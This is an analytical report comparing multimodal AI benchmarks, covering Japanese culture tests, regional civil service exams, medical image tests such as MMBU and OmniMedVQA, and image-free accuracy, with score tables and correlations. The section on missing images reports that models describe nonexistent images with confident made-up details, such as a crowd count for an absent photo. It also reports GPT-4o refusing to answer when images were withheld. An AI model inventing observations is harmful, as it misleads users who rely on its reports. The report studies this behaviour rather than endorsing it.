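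The four open models made for Japanese all score higher than predicted by a line fitted to the other eight, three of them by 10 to 17 points. Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B is the furthest above the line. It trails Qwen3-VL-8B by 14 points on the translated questions but leads it by 6, about two standard errors, on the Japanese-specific ones. Anyone choosing among the 12 open models by MMMU score would have passed over the best one for questions about Japanese culture.

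Local training clearly improves scores on JMMMU but has little visible effect on KMMMU, most likely because KMMMU's questions are harder. JMMMU's questions cover well-known art, buildings and events, and the open models score well above chance. KMMMU's local questions cover regulations and official standards, and four models had already failed every one of them. KMMMU would therefore be a poor test of whether a Korean model knows more than other models about ordinary Korean culture.

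The best models no longer score lower on the Japanese-specific part than on the translated part, but models with similar translated scores can still differ on the Japanese-specific questions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are 1.8 points apart on the translated questions, which is within sampling error, and 9.5 points apart on the Japanese-specific ones. GPT-4o and Claude showed the same pattern in 2024, at much lower scores.

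A model that knows the culture also has to be able to read the question. When the question is inside the image, Heron-NVILA-Lite's score drops from 59.2% to 26.7%, the rate expected from guessing, while Sarashina2.2 keeps most of its lead. Baek and colleagues found the two models comparable at copying out Japanese text, so character recognition can't fully explain the difference.

### Civil service exams from five regions

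Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on *EuraGovExam*, an image-only set of more than 8,000 scanned civil service questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. The variance in the models' scores was 2.5 times as large between regions as between subjects.

The order of the models also changes between sets of questions. For the 14 proprietary models, the rankings on the Korean and Japanese questions correlate at 0.85, but the rankings on the Taiwanese and Japanese questions correlate at only 0.46 (both calculated from the published scores). Gemini 3 Flash beats GPT-5 on the Taiwanese questions (97.3% to 94.8%) and the EU questions (89.5% to 83.9%), but loses on the Japanese questions (56.7% to 87.5%).

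The most striking low score on the Japanese questions is Gemini 3 Pro's, at about 30%, compared with 88% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues attribute the low Japanese scores to vertical text, mixed scripts and the small pronunciation marks printed beside characters. Those features can't easily explain Gemini 3 Pro's result, because it got 95% on JMMMU's Japanese-specific questions when they were entirely inside images. The exams differ in layout and subject, but a model that does that well on Japanese text in images should not be close to guessing on a civil service test.

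A fault in the testing seems more likely. The scoring script counts an answer as wrong if it is missing or not in the required form, and the tests cap response length, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. Some weak models score as low as 7%, far below the guessing rate of about 24%, so formatting failures are clearly common. Kim and colleagues' tables also give two slightly different scores for Gemini 3 Pro, 29.6% and 31.3%.

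Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between the Taiwanese and Japanese rankings rises from 0.46 to 0.69. The rankings still differ somewhat between regions, but the exams also differ in difficulty, subject mix, script and page layout, so the disagreement can't be attributed to local knowledge. The Taiwanese results would still have been a poor guide for a buyer with Japanese documents, even though the two writing systems share many characters.

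## Biomedical images and medically trained models

MMMU has a Health and Medicine part, so a hospital could ignore the overall score and look only at that. *InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new family of medical models, includes example questions from this part. One shows a bone marrow sample from a patient with bone lesions, kidney damage and an abnormal blood protein. A second gives a table of which wedding guests fell ill and asks which statistic measures the link between exposure and illness. A third asks which label on a drawing of the heart marks the atrioventricular node. Medical students answer questions like these in exams, and much of the work is recall and reasoning.

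A radiology department is more likely to ask what a particular scan shows. OmniMedVQA has questions of this kind, with images from 73 medical datasets, and they are much shorter than MMMU's medical questions. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 42 words per question in OmniMedVQA, 84 in MMMU's medical part, 107 in MMMU-Pro's, and 149 in MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 hard exam questions that often include part of the patient's history. The average is 14 or 15 in three older tests of medical images (PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE). A long question gives a model with medical knowledge more information to use besides the image.

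Knowledge and image reading don't always go together. Wei and colleagues scored nine models separately on what they knew about diseases and how well they described medical images, with GPT-5 as the grader. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79.8 out of 100 for describing images, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.9, but only 59.7 for disease knowledge. Given full case reports, Qwen had the right main diagnosis among its first five guesses about 40% of the time, and Gemini 66%. (The models saw a caption with each image they described, so the image scores aren't purely visual.)

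### Sixteen models on four medical tests

Zhu and colleagues ran 16 models on several medical tests themselves, with the models' built-in thinking mode switched off. Five of the models had extra medical training. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | MMMU medical | MMMU-Pro medical | MedXpertQA-MM | OmniMedVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
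| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 79.2 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| InfiMed2-27B (medical) | 77.9 | 71.0 | 59.4 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.3 | 58.4 | 40.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7 | 60.5 | 47.1 | 90.6 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 73.9 | 64.7 | 53.3 | 82.0 |
| Inkling | 73.2 | 60.5 | 56.0 | 69.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.0 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 70.6 |
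| InfiMed2-4B (medical) | 72.4 | 58.4 | 46.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.7 | 54.9 | 34.8 | 82.5 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 62.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 | 83.4 |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 60.8 | 40.6 | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 47.3 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 69.4 |

Models rank in nearly the same order on MMMU's medical questions as on MMMU-Pro's (rank correlation 0.92) and on MedXpertQA-MM (0.91), but their order on OmniMedVQA is almost unrelated (0.04). These correlations were calculated for this report from the published scores. GPT-5 ranks first on MMMU's medical questions but thirteenth on OmniMedVQA, six points behind Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Hulu-Med-32B ranks second to last on MMMU's medical questions but fifth on OmniMedVQA.

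With 16 models, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, so there could be a moderate relationship, but not one close to the 0.9 correlation between the exams. The correlation is still only 0.12 among the 11 general-purpose models, so the medically trained models aren't the reason it is low.

Even between exams, models' rankings agree more than their scores do. A trend line that predicts MedXpertQA-MM scores from scores on MMMU's medical questions is typically off by 8 points. Qwen3.5-9B beats Inkling by 3 points on MMMU's medical questions but trails it by almost 16 on MedXpertQA-MM. The top four models on MMMU's medical questions are within 2 points of each other, too close to rank on 1,752 questions.

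Some models may have answered a sample of the OmniMedVQA questions and others a larger set, although Zhu and colleagues write that every model answered the same questions. Before rounding, 12 of the 16 scores are exact multiples of 0.05, as they would be if the models had answered 2,000 questions, but the other four are not. Excluding those four doesn't make MMMU a good predictor, since the rank correlation between MMMU and OmniMedVQA scores among the remaining 12 models is −0.15.

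A more serious complication is that Zhu and colleagues asked models to think step by step on the exams but to answer directly on OmniMedVQA, so models that benefit most from reasoning may have lost their advantage. Familiarity with the images could also affect scores, since OmniMedVQA draws them from existing datasets that other developers may have trained on. InfiMed2-4B trained on a few hundred examples from OmniMedVQA and another image collection, but it already scored 90% before that step.

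### Training that moves the two kinds of test apart

A small experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the tests reward different things. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on the same 20,000 questions from PMC-VQA, a test built on figures from medical articles. They trained one copy on short answers and another on longer explanations that ended in the right answer.

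| Test | Trained on short answers | Trained on explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU medical | 58.56 | 69.81 | +11.25 |
| MMMU-Pro medical | 40.21 | 51.75 | +11.54 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 31.25 | 35.00 | +3.75 |
| PMC-VQA | 65.70 | 59.20 | −6.50 |
| OmniMedVQA | 83.19 | 77.00 | −6.19 |

Training on explanations raised all three exam scores but lowered the scores on PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA. Someone who looked only at MMMU's medical score would have seen an 11-point gain and missed a 6-point loss at naming what is in medical images. The difference in prompts can't explain all of this, because the PMC-VQA score fell even with the same step-by-step prompt as the exams. Part of the drop probably comes from answering habits, since a model trained on short answers has practised giving the kind of answer that PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA ask for.

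Scores on OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA reflect a mixture of image reading, test-taking habits and prior exposure to the questions, because both benchmarks are easy and have been public for years. A newer and much harder benchmark is designed to isolate image reading.

### MMBU

In *MMBU* (June 2026, updated October 2026), D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues assembled 78,000 questions from 410 datasets covering 35 types of imaging, from chest X-rays to electron microscopy. They left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models, accepted only labels made by people, and told the question writers to avoid disease names and anything else that might hint at the answer.

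The benchmark has four tasks:

- say what a whole image shows
- identify a region marked by a box
- identify a region marked by an outline
- find a named object and give the box around it

Each task has a closed version, with answers to choose from, and an open version, making eight formats in total. In the open version of the box task, an answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

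The main results use F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct answers that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 40 right has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.44. When every question has one right answer and the model always gives one answer, precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. D'Cunha and colleagues pool all the questions in a task before calculating F1.

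Claude Opus 5 leads the 21 models in all eight formats, but its best score is 0.478, on closed questions about whole images, where guessing scores 0.199. Without answer options, its score falls to 0.128. The best open-weight model on the closed version, InternVL3.5-8B, scores 0.381. These scores are low for models that answer most of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly, but they can't be compared directly with MMMU-Pro scores because the tests differ in their answer options and in how hard the questions are for people.

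Random guessing scores 0.172 at choosing the right box. All 16 open-weight models score lower, from 0.006 to 0.092, as do four of the five proprietary models. The fifth, Opus 5, scores 0.203.

The open models' below-chance scores don't show that they can't locate anything in a medical image, because the scores may also reflect how answers were marked. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.006, while a model that couldn't see the image at all would score about 0.17 by picking options at random. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find a valid option in it, so a model that replies with coordinates instead of a letter would get almost nothing. A later evaluation of eight models, with structured prompts and more context about each image, supports this explanation. Opus 5 got 49% on the same kind of question, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, got 24%. D'Cunha and colleagues warn against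 attributing differences between the two evaluations to the models alone, since the prompts and scoring also changed.

A test without the images suggests that most of the closed questions require them. Five open-weight models averaged 0.182 on these questions without the image, compared with 0.18 for guessing, and scored between 0.30 and 0.41 with it. Three of the five were slightly above chance without the image, so a few questions may be answerable from the text alone.

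### The order of frontier models

The later evaluation reports average accuracy over the eight formats. The table also gives accuracy on closed questions about whole images, scores on a harder open-ended set that is partly public and partly private, and MMMU-Pro scores from Vals AI where they exist. All values are percentages.

| Model | MMBU average | Whole image, closed | Hard set, public | Hard set, private | MMMU-Pro |
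|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 33.6 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.5 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.4 | 55.3 | 31.8 | 27.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.6 | 53.4 | 28.8 | 24.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 53.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 27.9 | 27.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.3 | 48.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.2 | 46.8 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
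| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 33.8 | 29.8 | – |

Vals AI had stopped running MMMU-Pro on new models, so it has no MMMU-Pro score for any of the three MMBU leaders. The three models with scores on both benchmarks fit the broad pattern. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about a point apart on MMMU-Pro and even closer on MMBU, and Qwen3.8-27B is behind them on both. These results are consistent with a correlation, but three models are too few to establish one.

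MMBU separates the strongest models much better than MMMU-Pro does. Opus 5.5 scores 9 points higher than Opus 5 on MMBU, while Opus 5 was only 10 points short of a perfect score on MMMU-Pro. If MMBU's roughly 25,000 questions are spread evenly over the formats, the standard error of each average is about 0.3 points, so the 2.8-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be due to chance.

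The average isn't a reliable guide to a single task, though. GPT-6 Astra is second overall but seventh of eight on closed questions about whole images, level with Qwen3.8-27B and 7 points behind its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It does better on other tasks, and has the best score on drawing a box from scratch. A hospital that wants help sorting scans into known categories might pay for Astra and get no better results than with the open Qwen model.

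The main evaluation includes five proprietary models with MMMU-Pro scores, and its ranking of them agrees less well with MMMU-Pro's. On closed questions about whole images, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 0.377 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.386, a difference within the margin of error, although Sonnet leads by 12 points on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation is 0.7 for all five models and 0.4 without Claude Haiku 4.5, whose 46% on MMMU-Pro looks like another faulty run. With so few models, neither correlation is strong evidence.

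All nine models with scores on the hard set do worse on the 9,303 private questions than on the 3,162 public ones, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. The gap could mean that the public answers leaked into training data, or just that the private questions are harder. D'Cunha and colleagues caution that the two sets draw on different sources, and that the private one includes datasets with licence restrictions. The models rank in almost the same order on both sets, with only Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol swapping places.

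### Before and after medical training

Several of the models tested on MMBU are medical versions of other models tested on it. Lingshu and OctoMed-7B started from Qwen2.5-VL, MedGemma from Google's Gemma 3, and LLaVA-Med from the LLaVA family. D'Cunha and colleagues compared these medical models with their base models on PathVQA (pathology slides), VQA-RAD (radiology teaching cases) and SLAKE (scans from public collections). They then repeated the comparison on the parts of MMBU that cover the same subjects.

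All the adapted models did better than their base models on the older tests, but only OctoMed also improved on the matching parts of MMBU. MedGemma stayed about the same there, and the Lingshu models got worse.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a scatter plot of unrelated models. In a scatter plot, a strong model usually beats a weak one on both VQA-RAD and MMBU, so the two tests correlate even if medical training helps only with VQA-RAD. Comparing a model with its own base removes most of that difference in strength. In the one-factor model, where g is general ability, b its weight and e everything else, the training changes the scores by

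change on the older test = b₁ × Δg + Δe₁

change on MMBU = b₂ × Δg + Δe₂

If the score rises on the older test but not on MMBU, the simplest explanation is that Δg is near zero and the whole gain comes from Δe₁, the change in skills or habits specific to the older test. But g could still have risen if something else cancelled its effect on MMBU, such as a new tendency to answer in the wrong format.

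That is a real possibility here. The table shows the changes in F1 (×100) on all of MMBU for the closed versions of the three naming tasks. The changes are differences between published scores, and most of those scores have error margins of 1 or 2 points.

| Base model | Medical version | Whole image | Region in a box | Outlined region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OctoMed-7B | +10.2 | +2.6 | −3.1 |
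| Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-4B | +2.1 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | −1.8 | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lingshu-32B | +1.3 | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B | −9.9 | −8.0 | −11.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Med-7B | −9.7 | −5.8 | −8.1 |

Lingshu-7B and LLaVA-Med score about 0.15 on whole images, below the 0.199 expected from guessing. Losing medical knowledge would not by itself push a score below chance, so medical training may have made these two worse at following the answer format. Lingshu-32B matches or beats its base on these three closed tasks, but it falls behind on choosing the right box, on all four open tasks and on the parts of MMBU that match the older tests. OctoMed-7B generally benefited from medical training but got worse on outlined regions. These results are too mixed to conclude simply that medical training doesn't transfer.

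The paired results on individual questions are similarly mixed. On most questions, the medical version and its base model did equally well. MedGemma-4B was right where its base was wrong on 18.7% of closed classification questions, and wrong where its base was right on 13.4%. The figures are 15.5% and 9.9% for OctoMed-7B, and 13.8% and 12.4% for Lingshu-32B. Models with more medical training data tended to have a higher share of wins (R² 0.41), but with about six pairs, a relationship that strong would appear by chance roughly one time in six.

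Gains on the older tests often fail to carry over, probably because models were trained on similar data. PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE include training questions as well as test questions, and D'Cunha and colleagues note that medical developers often train on such sets. A model could learn how the questions are worded, which answers are common and what the images usually contain. This wouldn't help on MMBU, which left out the commonly used datasets.

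The MMBU study can't prove that exposure to the older tests' training questions explains the difference in results, because the older tests and MMBU also differ in wording, difficulty, image sources and answer format. Wording alone can affect scores. When D'Cunha and colleagues wrote new questions for images from an earlier benchmark, scores changed by different amounts for different models. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same medical data, add the older tests' training questions for only one, and check whether only that copy improves on those tests. The MMBU comparison used finished models from several developers, who trained them in different ways. MedGemma also has a different image encoder from its base model, so its training data wasn't the only thing that changed.

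Lingshu's results also differ on a test with long case histories. Wei and colleagues gave models 625 published case reports, averaging 833 words and almost three images each, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Lingshu-7B listed the correct main diagnosis in its top five for 27.5% of cases, compared with 22.4% for its base model. Lingshu-32B scored 36.8% and its base 37.6%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 625 cases. Medical training therefore seems to have helped the 7-billion-parameter model with written cases, even though it did so badly on MMBU's images, but its 5-point gain is only about two standard errors. Medical training may add knowledge without much improving a model's ability to read images.

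### Judging whether two scans line up

Some medical image tasks need hardly any medical knowledge. One example is checking that software has lined up two brain scans properly before doctors or researchers combine them. People usually do this by eye. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (Callaghan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do it instead.

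The study used 52 pairs of well-aligned MRI and PET scans and a misaligned copy of each pair, made by shifting or rotating one scan by at least 2.5 millimetres or 3.5 degrees. Guessing would score 50% on the resulting 104 cases. Each pair was shown both as one scan laid semi-transparently over the other and as MRI outlines drawn on the PET scan. The models answered after seeing zero, two or three examples.

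The outlines were much harder. With no examples, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on them at 75%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the outlines with two examples and 97.1% on the overlaid scans.

MMMU-Pro scores predict accuracy well here. Fourteen of the models have MMMU-Pro scores in Vals AI's table, ranging from 83.0% to 90.6%. In a new calculation, the rank correlation between those scores and the models' average accuracy over the six set-ups is 0.88, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.96. That is surprisingly high, given that the models' MMMU-Pro scores are so close together and the task is unrelated to college exams. On both measures, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 rank first and second, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 are the bottom two.

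The agreement is much weaker for any one set-up, ranging from 0.23 for overlaid scans with three examples to 0.77 for outlines with two. GPT-5.4 is ninth of the 14 on MMMU-Pro but first on overlaid scans with two examples. Averaging over set-ups cancels out many of these peculiarities, as averaging over many benchmarks does, but a hospital would use only one way of displaying the scans.

Deliberately shifted scans may not resemble the mistakes that alignment software makes, so Callaghan and colleagues also tested models on 30 real failures and 10 good alignments. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, with 93% on outlines without examples, and GPT-6 Astra scored between 80% and 90%. A model that labeled all 40 as misaligned would score 75%, so these results are less impressive than they sound.

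A hospital with its own data can also train a small model on it. Callaghan and colleagues trained two on the outline task, using up to 2,143 scanning sessions. One was MedGemma 1.5, which had scored 50 to 54% on outlines before this training. The other was ResNet-18, a 2016 image classifier with 11 million parameters that can't read questions and so has no MMMU score. After training, both scored above 98%, higher than the frontier models. The paper's text gives the best frontier score on this task as 85.6%, but its table lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.5%. With more than about 40 scanning sessions to train on, both small models did at least as well as the frontier models.

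The trained models were less reliable on new kinds of images. They still did reasonably well on outlines drawn over a different kind of MRI scan, but their accuracy there fell as training data increased, perhaps because they were learning details specific to PET scans. On the overlaid version of the same scans, MedGemma labeled every case as aligned and scored 50%. GPT-6 Astra, with no training on the task and no examples, scored 87.5%.

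## Scores earned without looking at the image

A model can sometimes answer a visual question without seeing the picture. For example, when asked how tall the refrigerator in a video is, it can give the height of a typical refrigerator. Image-free accuracy is a model's score when testers withhold the images, and it is high on MMMU. Yuan and colleagues gave five models from different companies only the text of the MMMU questions, and on average they answered 51.2% correctly. GPT-4 scored 33.8% without images in 2023.

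Scores earned without looking at the image could explain some of the agreement between MMMU and other visual tests. If knowledge learned from text helps on both MMMU and a hospital's X-ray questions, the same models will do well on both, even if skill at reading MMMU's images doesn't help with X-rays.

### How two tests can agree without sharing a visual skill

Each score has two parts:

score = image-free accuracy + gain from the image

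Here are five invented models on two tests:

| Model | Test 1, no image | Gain | Total | Test 2, no image | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 34 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| B | 30 | 8 | 38 | 25 | 14 | 39 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 46 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| D | 50 | 8 | 58 | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| E | 60 | 14 | 74 | 55 | 12 | 67 |

The totals correlate at 0.95, and both tests rank the models in the same order. The gains average 10 points on each test. They differ from that average by 4, −2, −4, −2 and 4 on the first test, and by −2, 4, 0, −4 and 2 on the second. The products of these pairs add up to zero, so the correlation between the gains is exactly 0, and all the agreement between the totals comes from the image-free scores.

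More generally, with T for image-free accuracy and G for the gain, the covariance of two totals (the average product of their distances from the mean) is

cov(T₁ + G₁, T₂ + G₂) = cov(T₁, T₂) + cov(T₁, G₂) + cov(G₁, T₂) + cov(G₁, G₂)

In the example, only the first term is nonzero. With real models, the other terms can also matter. A model that knows more may also make better use of an image, but a model that scores 80% without the image can gain at most 20 points from seeing it.

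*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports how six models scored on questions from two medical journals, JAMA and NEJM, with and without the images.

| Model | JAMA score | JAMA gain | NEJM score | NEJM gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 3.7 | 80.9 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 9.9 | 80.0 | 14.9 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 2.1 | 80.9 | 13.9 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 2.0 | 75.9 | 9.4 |
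| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 1.1 | 66.9 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 7.9 |

A new calculation from these figures gives a correlation above 0.99 for the totals and −0.32 for the gains. This resembles the invented example, but the correlation for the gains depends heavily on GPT-4o, which often refused to answer when the image was missing. Those refusals probably inflate its NEJM gain. Without GPT-4o, the gains correlate at +0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.94. DeepSeek-VL2's NEJM gain is also unreliable, because its score with images comes from a larger set of questions. Six models are enough to show that the totals agree, but too few to show whether the gains do.

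Gu and colleagues don't report how the ranking changes when images are removed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with o3 on JAMA with images and almost 8 points behind it without them. A buyer who saw only the total scores would not know about this difference.

### What models score when the image is missing

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks with and without images. The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, two video tests, the radiology test VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM, and MicroVQA, which has 1,042 questions about microscope images. On average, each model kept 70 to 80% of its normal accuracy without images. The share of accuracy kept, averaged over the four models, ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top.

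These percentages include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in the study all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scored 75% with images and tossed a coin without them would still keep 67% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues don't correct for this. One can do so by subtracting the guessing rate g from both scores:

share kept = (image-free accuracy − g) / (normal accuracy − g)

The table applies this correction to the nine cases where the paper gives exact counts, assuming four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the other two tests.

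| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Gain | Share kept | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 55% | 35% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 73% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 49% | 31% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 67% | 52% |
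| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 75% | 64% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 47% | 25% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 71% | 57% |

Even after the correction, the models keep between a quarter and two thirds of their accuracy without the image. That is a lot, especially for MMMU-Pro, which already excludes the questions that text-only models could answer in 2024.

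Asadi and colleagues write that, in every case they tested, accuracy without the images was higher than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, where it gained more from the images than it scored without them.

Gemini 3 Pro also scores highest of the three models on every benchmark when the images are included and lowest when they are removed. So its lead comes from the images and holds on all three benchmarks, which is the opposite of the invented example. Some of this could be an artefact, because a model that declines to answer when the image is missing gets a low image-free score and so a large gain.

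Image-free accuracy also shows only what a model can do without the image, not what it does when it has one. A follow-up study, *Mirage Probes* (2026), notes that the output alone can't reveal whether a model ignored an image it was given, so it compares answers with and without the image as a proxy.

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, tried to separate these abilities statistically. They gave 24 models MMMU's validation questions in four forms: complete, image only, text only, and with neither. They modelled each model's ability as a base level, plus an image ability when there is an image, a text ability when there is text, and a combining ability when there are both. The top model on MMMU was strong at combining the two, while the second and third relied more on text. The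 estimates need some caution because the questions the method rated as needing both image and text were mostly not the ones that people needed both to answer.

The wording of the request also affects how accurately a model answers without the image. Testers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA than when they didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the mention in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. If the wording made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

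They suggest that models use hidden patterns when they answer as if they had an image, but not when they are told to guess. That may be right, but the prompt to guess also included a request for reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Either way, a check in which models are told to guess probably underestimates how much of a test they can answer from the text.

When models aren't told that an image is missing, they usually describe one anyway. On 200 questions sent without images, the models gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave an estimate of 98 people when asked about the size of a crowd in a nonexistent photo.

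ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions without the images. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on questions from the same source and they had not. The result shows that a model can do very well on ReXVQA from the wording alone, but not that the frontier models got their scores that way.

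### General knowledge or quirks of one test

A shortcut based on general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, could help on many tests, which would raise the correlations between their scores. A shortcut based on a quirk in how one test's makers wrote their questions helps only on that test, unless another test shares its templates or sources. For example, some CV-Bench questions ask which object is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that include one.

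Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, developed a way to measure such quirks, the Test-set Stress-Test. It uses k-fold cross-validation, here with k = 5:

1. Divide the test's questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers in four of the parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and record the probability it gives to each right option.
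4. Repeat until each part has served once as the fifth.

Every question then has a bias score from a model that never trained on it. If the answer is a number instead of an option, the score depends on how close the model gets. The benchmark's score is the average across questions. Brown and colleagues subtract the score Qwen2-7B got before training to find out how much it learned from the test itself.

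| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference | GPT-4o, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(The GPT-4o column gives the share of right answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

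Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on MMMU's text. Its score improved by 5.4 points when measured by the share of right answers rather than by probabilities, about the same as on MMStar, a test whose makers selected questions that need the image. Yet GPT-4o got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that these answers come mostly from knowledge models already have rather than from patterns in the test. A stronger model than Qwen2-7B might find patterns that it missed.

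They also removed the 100 MMMU questions on which the training had helped most. The gain from vision for one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range that random removal produces. On VSI-Bench, they removed 54% of the questions with hand-written filters aimed at the benchmark's quirks. One model's gain from vision rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

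The part of an MMMU score that models earn without the image should therefore carry over to other tests of knowledge. It also varies a lot between models. When Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision on MMMU, using a larger language model raised the score more than enabling vision did.

### Shortcuts in medical questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 7,706 questions from six medical tests, including the health part of MMMU. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% on the complete questions, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Guessing would score 22.1%.

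The study's results for individual models allow a better test of the invented example than the six models from Gu and colleagues do. In a new calculation for 16 models, those with higher image-free accuracy also tended to gain more from the image (correlation 0.92). GPT-5.4 scored 61.6% without images and gained 11.7 points from them, while the small Qwen3-VL-2B scored 35.4% and gained 2.1. Image-free accuracy still accounts for about 70% of the variation in the full scores and the gain for about 30%, if the variation they share is split equally between them.

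This weakens the suspicion that visual tests agree only about how well models handle text. But a gain on one test may not carry over to another. On MMMU's health questions, Qwen3.5-9B beat GPT-5.4 nano by 63.3% to 47.1%. About 7 points of that lead came from text and 9 from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, the images raised Qwen's score by only 1 point more than GPT-5.4 nano's. A buyer relying on the MMMU result would have overestimated Qwen's advantage in reading medical images on that test.

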